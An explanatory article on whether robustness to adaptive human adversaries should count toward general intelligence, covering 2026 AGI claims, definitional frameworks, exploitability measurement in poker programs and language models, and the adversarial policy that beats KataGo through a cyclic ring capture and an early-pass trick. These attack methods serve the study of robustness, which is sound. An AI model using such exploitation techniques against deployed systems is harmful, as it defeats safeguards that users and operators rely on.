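# Should robustness to adaptive human adversaries be part of the definition of general intelligence?

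## The dispute over what counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human-level or better ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, and the lack of one drew public attention in September 2026, when two of the industry's best-known executives announced that AGI had arrived. Neither said whether a system counts as generally intelligent if it outperforms people on ordinary tests but fails when someone studies it for weaknesses. Most published definitions also leave this question open.

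### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra could mark the arrival of AGI ("I think it might be about this model") and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He presented this as a personal judgment, saying "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" and then "I think we're there", according to the Washington Post's account as relayed by The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's report, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview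 with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, saying that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra, or the next.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. On 6 September he posted on X that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and added: "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team. 400K GPUs coming online next". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes the post in full and gives the definition that Huang and Nvidia have used elsewhere, a system that passes professional certifications and standardized tests across many fields with top-tier scores. The post did not mention that definition. TechSpot (2026) counted this as Huang's second such declaration of the year. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours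 that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society, a research society with its own journal and conference, responded to the claims with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. It then compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, including a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer,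 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society also distinguished Astra's achievements from those of a stronger internal OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, that model had generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and Astra only formalized and verified it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny.

These scores all measure how well Astra did on tasks prepared in advance, not how well it performs against a person who has spent a week looking for ways to make it fail. Whether that is an omission depends on what "AGI" means, and published definitions differ.

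### What the definitions require

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this wording has not changed since at least March 2019. The definition doesn't mention hostile people, but it implies some robustness to them because a good deal of paid work involves opponents. A negotiator, fraud investigator or cashier who falls for every trick is bad at the job, so a system that outperforms people in these jobs must handle tricks at least as well as they do. But because the definition requires only "most" work, a system could fail at all such jobs and still qualify if they make up a small enough share of the economy.

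Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, raised another objection to the economic standard in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson objected that nobody had specified which humans, at what, or under what conditions. The conditions matter here because the presence of an attacker is one of them.

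In "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to be more exact by grading systems on two axes, generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Performance is how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill: a Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an Expert one the 90th, an Exceptional one the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching that standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, chatbots were at the lowest level of AGI, Emerging, which is roughly the level of an unskilled person.

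Morris and colleagues also proposed six principles for defining AGI. A definition should concern capabilities rather than inner processes, combine generality with performance, cover cognitive but not necessarily physical tasks, depend on what a system could do rather than on whether it is deployed, use tasks that people value in real life, and describe a path rather than a single endpoint. Resistance to attack is not among the six principles, but none of them rules it out. A laboratory can attack a system before anyone deploys it, and many of the tasks that people value involve other people with interests of their own.

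The paper comes closest to this question in its discussion of testing. Morris and colleagues write that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. They want a living benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, but they expect that the failures still undiscovered will at some point be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". They add that individual humans are inconsistent too, and nobody denies them general intelligence. This is reasonable unless someone is steering the system toward its atypical failures. An adversary can make a failure that would occur once in a million ordinary uses occur every time, so its rarity no longer makes it irrelevant. The top grade has a similar problem. A program might beat every champion in ordinary matches but lose to an amateur who has prepared specifically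 for it, and it is unclear whether that program "outperforms 100% of humans".

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Hendrycks, Song and 31 co-authors, takes a psychometric approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition built on decades of intelligence testing. The paper adapts human test batteries to ten components, such as reasoning, memory and perception, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with strong results on knowledge and very weak ones on storing long-term memories. Resistance to attack does not appear in the definition or in the authors' summary of the framework, and the human tests behind the framework were not made to measure it. Those tests put standard questions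 to everyone, whereas an adaptive adversary would study one candidate's wrong answers and write new questions to make that candidate fail.

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects skill as a measure of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill at a known task. A chess program can play well without the general intelligence a person needs to learn the game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from what it has met before.

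Chollet's paper uses the word "robustness" for the first stage of a spectrum that runs through flexibility to generality. He is concerned with situations that a system's creator did not plan for, rather than ones that an adversary planned, though he lists open-ended adversarial tests among the possible alternatives to his own benchmark. Under his definition, unlike the others, losing to the same trick a hundred times in a row is direct evidence of low intelligence, however well the system plays against everyone else, because it has acquired no skill from the experience.

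These approaches measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one stylized claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and it could not be judged under the economic one without data on whether machines were replacing workers. Some of the confusion comes from conflating separate dimensions, such as generality and level of ability. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Robustness may be another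 dimension, or it may already be part of what "level" means.

### Average cases, worst cases and errors at random

Suppose a receptionist in an office building admits people who have business there and turns away those who don't. She sees a thousand visitors a day and makes one mistake, so her average-case performance on ordinary visitors is 99.9%. Her worst-case performance is how well she handles whichever visitor and story would be hardest for her, and the average gives almost no information about it. If s(x) is the quality of her decision on case x, the average case is the expected value of s(x) over the visitors who normally come, and the worst case is the minimum of s(x) over all who could come.

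Now a thief arrives. He tries a different story each morning, watches her reaction and adjusts, which makes him an adaptive adversary. On the fortieth morning he finds that she waves through any courier whose parcel needs a signature upstairs. A human receptionist would probably have recognized his face by the third day. A frozen system, one whose parameters do not change while it is under attack, does not learn from losing in this way, and the courier story works on the forty-first morning and every morning after that. Her daily record barely registers the change: two mistakes in 1,001 visitors where there used to be one in 1,000. (Frozen parameters do not rule out memory of every kind. An AI system can keep written notes, and Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system's memory sits in its parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail.)

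How quickly the thief succeeds depends on his attacker access, meaning what he is allowed to see and do. This includes how many attempts he gets, whether he can read the receptionist's private notes on how suspicious he seemed (the counterpart of a program's internal outputs), and whether he can rewind the morning and try a different second sentence on a receptionist in exactly the same state of mind. Attackers can often rewind software this way but can never rewind a person, so any comparison between a machine's robustness and a human's has to state the access on each side. In some games, researchers can calculate exactly how badly a strategy does in the worst case. This measure, called exploitability, is how much the strategy loses, relative to optimal play, against the opponent best suited to beat it.

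Robustness in this sense differs from ordinary reliability, which concerns errors that nobody is trying to cause. Astra makes many such errors. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that the length of task Astra can complete alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, with no attacker involved. Some definitions of AGI cover reliability. Marcus's definition, which Morris and colleagues review, includes "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Morris and colleagues also say that a model does not perform well enough if it writes code that isn't reliably correct.

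The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. If the receptionist's mistakes are random, a second receptionist who checks her decisions independently will cut them from one in a thousand to one in a million. But the courier story will probably fool an exact copy of her too. Copies of an AI model share their parameters, so adding copies protects much better against random errors than against an adversary.

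### Three possible answers, and what hangs on them

Robustness might be part of general intelligence. On this view, general intelligence includes the ability to notice that someone is exploiting you and change your behavior, and a system without it has a gap in its abilities, just as GPT-5 had one in long-term memory. Anyone who holds this view needs a standard that people can meet, since people who fall for cons are still generally intelligent.

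Robustness might instead be a quantity separate from general intelligence. A system could then be an AGI and still be easy to exploit, just as a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, and an accurate description would report both. This view fits the evidence best if robustness and capability turn out to vary independently. If robustness rises reliably with capability, measuring it separately adds little.

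Alternatively, robustness to adaptive human adversaries might be irrelevant to the definition of general intelligence. Failures under attack would then be a problem for security engineers, and a developer claiming to have built AGI would not need to mention them. This view is strongest when the attacks require access that no one has in practice, or when they make a system misbehave without revealing any lack of ability.

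The choice of definition has practical effects because people have attached consequences to the term. The best-known example is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison traced the clause through OpenAI's statements and press reports. In 2019 OpenAI spoke of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to recognize AGI only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. On 27 April 2026 they replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. Microsoft's license, now non-exclusive, runs through 2032, as OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*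 confirms, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read this as the end of the clause. So when Brockman later welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Microsoft lost no rights as a result.

Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition also sets when regulation takes effect. Lawmakers cannot settle the definition with a negotiated profit figure, as the two companies did. Forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and of 2116 for the full automation of labor. The dates now look outdated, but they are sixty-nine years apart for two descriptions that sound nearly equivalent. Adding a clause about adversaries to the definition could also shift a forecast.

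The AGI label creates a safety risk if people infer too much from it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and people writing one may be tempted to cite a high AGI level as evidence. Morris and colleagues suggest that reaching Expert AGI would probably ease the risk of incorrect task execution, and they link greater autonomy to higher levels of performance. Inferring lower risk from a higher level is sound for random errors, but it needs another premise for errors that a stranger can provoke, because a percentile earned on ordinary tasks gives little indication of how often a determined attacker can cause the failure he wants.

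## Poker programs and the measurement of exploitability

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some forms of poker. They can't do this for a chatbot or a shopkeeping agent, because nobody knows how effective the best possible attack would be. Poker therefore shows most clearly how far average-case and worst-case performance can differ. Programs that were almost equal in ordinary competition performed very differently against an opponent who knew their strategies.

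### Best responses and equilibria

A strategy, in game theory, gives the probability of each action in every situation a player could face. Let u(s, t) be the average winnings per game of a player who uses strategy s against an opponent who uses t. The opponent's best response to s is the t that makes u(s, t) as small as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, every equilibrium gives the first player the same average result, v, which is the value of the game. The exploitability of s is how far s falls short of that value against its best response:

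exploitability(s) = v − min over t of u(s, t)

If the players take turns in each seat, any advantage of position cancels out and v is zero. The exploitability of a strategy is then the most that any opponent can win from it per game, on average.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploitability differs from ordinary success. Let a win count 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and suppose people in a town play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. A visitor who always plays rock averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a game, the most any strategy can earn against them. But an opponent who knows the visitor's strategy will play paper and win every game, so the visitor's exploitability is 1, the highest possible. The equilibrium strategy, which picks each option a third of the time, has an exploitability of zero but averages nothing against the townspeople. As a compromise, a player could choose rock half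 the time and pick at random otherwise, which averages 0.2 a game against the town and loses an average of 0.5 a game against someone who always plays paper.

In this game, playing safely means winning less. The difference is usually smaller in poker, because ordinary players make mistakes that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy.

### Limit hold'em, where the worst case is known

In Texas hold'em each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. In each round of betting a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the last bet) or raise. Heads-up limit hold'em, the version with two players and fixed bet sizes, has about 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved the game with a program called Cepheus.

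Their method, CFR+, is a form of counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program learns by playing against itself. At each decision, the program calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than its current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's "regret". In later rounds it chooses actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals, and over many rounds its play approaches an equilibrium. CFR+ never lets a total fall below zero, so the program can return to an action that has long looked bad as soon as it proves useful. The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

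Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A professional aims to win at least 50 mbb from weaker opponents, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 mbb, so at a table with a $1 big blind, the opponent best able to exploit it would win about a tenth of a cent per hand on average.

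The word "essentially" has an exact meaning here. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) imagine someone playing the best response to Cepheus without error, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so the average result per hand over this lifetime has a standard error of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb. To be 95% confident of finishing ahead, the player needs an edge of 1.64 standard errors, which is roughly 1 mbb per hand. With a smaller edge, the player has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

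The extended paper also measures how much older programs lose to Cepheus in actual play and to a best response. The figures below are in mbb per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0 | 0.986 |

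Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed finer detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case. Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but a best response would have won 235 mbb from it, almost five times a professional's target. The matches against people and against a near-perfect program didn't reveal this weakness because neither opponent was using full knowledge of Polaris's strategy to exploit it.

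The Cepheus website let people play against the program and inspect its strategy, which is more access than attackers usually get. Over two years, Cepheus won an average of 170 mbb per hand across more than 3.5 million hands. Many visitors were casual and quit early, so Bowling and colleagues also looked at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked these players on half of their hands and scored them on the other half, to keep lucky players from looking skilled. The best fifth still lost 87 mbb per hand.

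Cepheus never changes its strategy, so a trick that beats it will keep working, but no trick can win much. A system can therefore be robust without adapting if someone has already worked out near-optimal behavior for every situation it will face. For limit hold'em, a single game with fixed bets, that strategy takes up about 11 terabytes. Chollet's objection to using skill as a measure of intelligence also applies to robustness, since Cepheus is almost impossible to exploit but can only play limit hold'em.

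### A lower bound for no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the game has more than 10^160 decision points. No computer can calculate a best response in a game that large. Until about 2016, the leading programs relied on abstraction. Their designers grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes and solved the smaller game that resulted. During play, the programs translated each real situation into its nearest counterpart in the smaller game. Researchers compared the programs by playing them against each other at the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

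Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a test that gives a minimum figure for the exploitability of such a program. The test, local best response, plays as the program's opponent. It can look up the probability of every action the program might take with any hand, but it can't see the program's cards. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 possible pairs, less those that conflict with its own cards.
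2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with that pair, and rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it needs no approximation.
3. On its own turn, it calculates how often its hand would win if nobody bet again. It then works out the average profit from calling and from each bet size on a fixed list, counting the chance that the program folds at once.
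4. It takes the most profitable action, or folds if none has a positive expected value.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the test can check or bet 10 with a weak hand. The program would fold 60% of the hands it might hold if the test bet. The test's hand beats 40% of those and 10% of the rest. If the test checks, it wins 28% of the time, for an expected value of 2.8 chips. If it bets, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 from folds plus 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) from calls, a total of 3.2 chips, so the test bluffs.

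The test looks only one action ahead, and a true best response would do at least as well, so the test's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling applied it to four competition programs: two versions of Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in 2016. With the test's most effective settings, each program lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, each match between the top three programs was decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition but lost more to the test than Act1 did.

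Most of the losses came from card abstraction, which made the programs treat different hands as identical, whereas the test used its exact cards. The test could win heavily with only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs' simplified games almost always included, so the losses did not depend on unfamiliar bet sizes. A program that distinguished every hand but included few bet sizes was vulnerable to unfamiliar bets instead, and lost 2,403 mbb when the test could choose from 56 sizes.

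The test can also underestimate how exploitable a program is. When Lisý and Bowling restricted it to that last program's own bet sizes, the test lost 536 mbb per hand, although a full best response would have won 90. A large win for the test therefore proves that a program is exploitable, but the test can also lose to an exploitable program.

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) also tested their poker program, DeepStack, against local best response. DeepStack does not store a strategy for the whole game. At each decision it solves the part of the game just ahead, using a neural network to estimate what later positions are worth. In theory, there is a proof that its exploitability shrinks as the network's errors shrink and as it spends more computation on each decision. The proof does not cover the version that played, which considered only a few bet sizes to save time. Local best response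 lost more than 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack under every setting. Moravčík and colleagues say this does not prove DeepStack flawless, only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

### Matches against professionals

Local best response has access to the program's strategy, which no human opponent gets. Matches against professionals are closer to the situation of the thief and the receptionist, because the professionals must work out the program's weaknesses from its behavior alone.

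In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, an abstraction-based program, by 91 mbb per hand. Poker players consider that a very large margin, though Moravčík and colleagues note that even the match's 80,000 hands may be too few to rule out luck. A year later, local best response won far more from similar programs, at least 3,180 mbb per hand. The comparison is rough because the programs were different, but it suggests how much an attacker gains from reading the strategy directly.

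DeepStack's own match, in late 2016, was a weaker test of adaptation. DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 mbb per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Each player had four weeks to complete 3,000 hands. Only 11 finished, one after the deadline, and DeepStack beat 10 of the 11 by a statistically significant margin. Three thousand hands is a small sample for finding a subtle flaw, and the players did not specialize in the two-player game.

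*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes a January 2017 match in which four leading specialists played 120,000 hands against the program Libratus over 20 days. The players shared $200,000 in payments that depended partly on their results. Libratus won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand and beat each of the four individually.

During the match, Libratus used the professionals' bets to decide which parts of its strategy to improve. It started with a precomputed strategy, which it followed closely in the first two betting rounds, and it solved later positions in more detail as they arose. In the early rounds it rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it knew, which gave the professionals a weakness to look for. Each day it recorded which first-round bet sizes they used most and how far these were from the sizes it already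 had. Overnight it calculated proper responses to the most important ones, and by morning it added those that were ready. PSC's *CMU Group Describes "Superhuman" Poker AI in Science* (2017) reports that the program used the Pittsburgh center's Bridges supercomputer to play and to formulate its strategy.

The program could also have adapted by modeling each opponent and attacking that player's mistakes. Brown and Sandholm largely avoided this because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable in turn. A rock-paper-scissors player who switches to paper against a habitual rock player will lose if the opponent was only pretending and now switches to scissors. The overnight repairs carried much less of this risk because they moved the strategy closer to equilibrium and worked against any opponent. One variant of the repairs relied on the opponent's habits, but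 Libratus used it only against a player who chose the bet size being repaired most of the time.

Brown and Sandholm also found that improving results against fixed opponents can make the worst case worse. When they removed low-probability actions from Libratus's initial strategy, it went from narrowly losing to the previous best program to narrowly beating it, but it also became more predictable and so more exploitable. The full Libratus kept those actions for the later betting rounds. In poker variants small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, its way of responding to unfamiliar bets cut exploitability from 1,465 mbb to 119 mbb.

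The match is strong evidence that Libratus as a whole, including the repairs it computed each night, could withstand four skilled people who had almost three weeks to study it. It is weaker evidence that the repairs helped, because the professionals never played a version without them. No one can calculate Libratus's exploitability in the full game, so an opponent with better access to the program might still have found a weakness.

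### Why more players weaken the guarantee

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's next program, played six-player no-limit hold'em. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports an experiment in which five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands with it over 12 days. Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25, about two standard errors above zero. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so opponents could study how Pluribus played. Pluribus never adjusted to their habits, but when it searched ahead, it allowed for other players switching among four strategies later in the hand. This helped it avoid one-sided play that an alert opponent could punish.

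Like Cepheus, Pluribus held up against adaptive opponents without adapting to them, but it lacked the same mathematical backing. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who abandons the equilibrium strategy cannot gain by it, and whatever he fails to win goes to the other player, so the equilibrium player is safe whatever the opponent does. With three players this no longer follows. If the winnings u1, u2 and u3 add up to zero and the second player changes strategy, equilibrium ensures only that u2 does not rise, and the first player can still lose money to the third.

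Players may also fail to coordinate on the same equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. If the ring is marked like a clock face, one player might choose 12 from the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8, another might choose 1 from 1, 5 and 9, and the third might choose 7 from 3, 7 and 11. The first two then end up side by side, while the third is far from both. Facebook AI, which employed Brown at the time, wrote in its announcement of Pluribus that a player in such a game can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy.

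Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on equilibrium for six players and aimed for a program that consistently beats strong humans. That brings back the uncertainty of ordinary testing. For instance, the experiment did not cover collusion, because the organizers did not tell the professionals who else was playing. Two opponents who shared information or coordinated their bets might have done better. Most situations where people would use an AGI also involve more than two parties, or outcomes in which everyone can gain or lose together. The exact definition of exploitability no longer gives a complete measure of robustness in those situations.

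Even in two-sided games, beating the best humans once does not show that a system is robust to humans who adapt. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat the systems as they gained experience against them. They suggest that this may be because the training methods, unlike those used for two-player poker, were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

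### Language models at poker

General-purpose language models are much closer than Cepheus or Libratus to what people mean by AGI, but they play poker much worse. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta et al., 2025) tested models including GPT-4 and found that all fell short of optimal play. Further training on poker decisions helped, though matches against GPT-4 showed the limits of only imitating good moves.

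By 2026 the newest models played considerably better. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models over 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against a program whose strategy is close to equilibrium. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb per hand, about twice the 646 lost by a player that always folded. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160. The models still made elementary errors, and GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands.

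Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cut the losses further without retraining. Its software describes the current situation to the model, supplies advice written by expert players and rules out actions the experts consider unreasonable. GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb per hand without this help and 57 with it. The advice also lost 132 when a simple rule replaced the model, so the combination did better than either part alone. Slumbot, the winner of the last computer poker competition in 2018, had lost 194 to the same opponent.

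These results against one fixed opponent are weak evidence about exploitability. The 2016 version of Slumbot lost only about 12 mbb per hand to that year's competition winner, yet local best response won about 4,000 mbb per hand from it. Provost and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. A player can choose an action that loses money even against an equilibrium player, or choose a reasonable action too often or too rarely, like someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent that never adapts, such as the one in their benchmark, punishes only the first kind.

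They have reason to think the models also make many mistakes of the second kind, and call the models "likely highly exploitable". The models tend to decide each hand separately, without accounting for what their play reveals across all the hands they could hold. Facing an opening raise, GPT-5.3 reraises only with its very best cards and calls with almost everything else. An opponent who notices this can fold to the reraise unless they hold an excellent hand.

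*Skill Issue* (2026) found a similar pattern in Kuhn poker, a game with one betting round and a deck of only a jack, a queen and a king. Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small model from Google, bet often with the king and almost never bluffed with the jack. When the model bets, an opponent with the queen can be nearly certain that it has the king and should always fold, so the model wins nothing extra with its strongest card. An opponent who hadn't noticed this habit might mistake it for sound, cautious play.

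Provost and colleagues left the measurement of exploitability to future work, and one obstacle is cost. Even with a single bet size, local best response can need about 1,300 times as much computation as ordinary play, because the tester must find out what the program would do with every possible hand. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a hand in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the test could cost up to $400 a hand, and more if the tester has to repeat each question to estimate probabilities. The test may also need many hands, since Lisý and Bowling averaged their results over 100,000.

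A language model could also avoid the problem by using an external solver. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026) compared language models with specialized algorithms at two simpler forms of hold'em and introduced a system that gets the equilibrium action from a solver. An agent that follows a good solver could be very hard to exploit at poker. Whether that counts as the agent's own robustness depends on whether a definition of AGI allows tools, and the method works only where a solver exists. For systems that are too large or require too much computation for local best response, researchers can instead train an opponent against one particular system and measure how much it wins, as they have done with Go programs.

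## Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

Go has about 10^172 possible states, too many to calculate a program's exploitability. Researchers instead train an adversarial policy, which learns to beat one particular opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained one against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human, although the adversary itself lost to beginners.

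### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

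The "cyclic" attack beats KataGo by capturing a ring of its stones, which gives the attack its name. The attacker first builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring loosely from outside, fills its liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could easily prevent this, usually by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties. Instead it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

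### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores continuations, and programmers measure its length in "visits". More visits per move make KataGo stronger, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best humans at around 128.

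The researchers gave their adversary gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access to it. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's parameters stayed fixed throughout.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position.

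The researchers first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo that played without any search, because an adversary that loses every game learns very little. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version, through 11 networks in all. The researchers then kept the strongest network as the opponent and repeatedly increased its search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

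Their first adversary used a cruder trick. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won. It won 99.9% of games this way, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass early, then trained a new adversary, which found the cyclic attack.

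That second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's own training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, used a higher estimate of KataGo's training and made it 10%. The adversary always used 600 visits per move, and its win rate fell as KataGo searched more:

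| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games played at 10 million visits, the attacker's true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% is remarkable, because KataGo searched more than 16,000 times as much as its opponent. A search that long takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

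More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues retested it on ten games that it had lost to an earlier adversary while using 1,600 visits per move, starting each from the last position where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the final adversary, which had trained against longer searches, set its traps further ahead. KataGo lost games to this adversary at a million visits, and in five positions from those games it still chose a losing move after a billion.

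### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary that beats KataGo is otherwise weak at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. In a month of public play on KGS, an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Beginners can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals.

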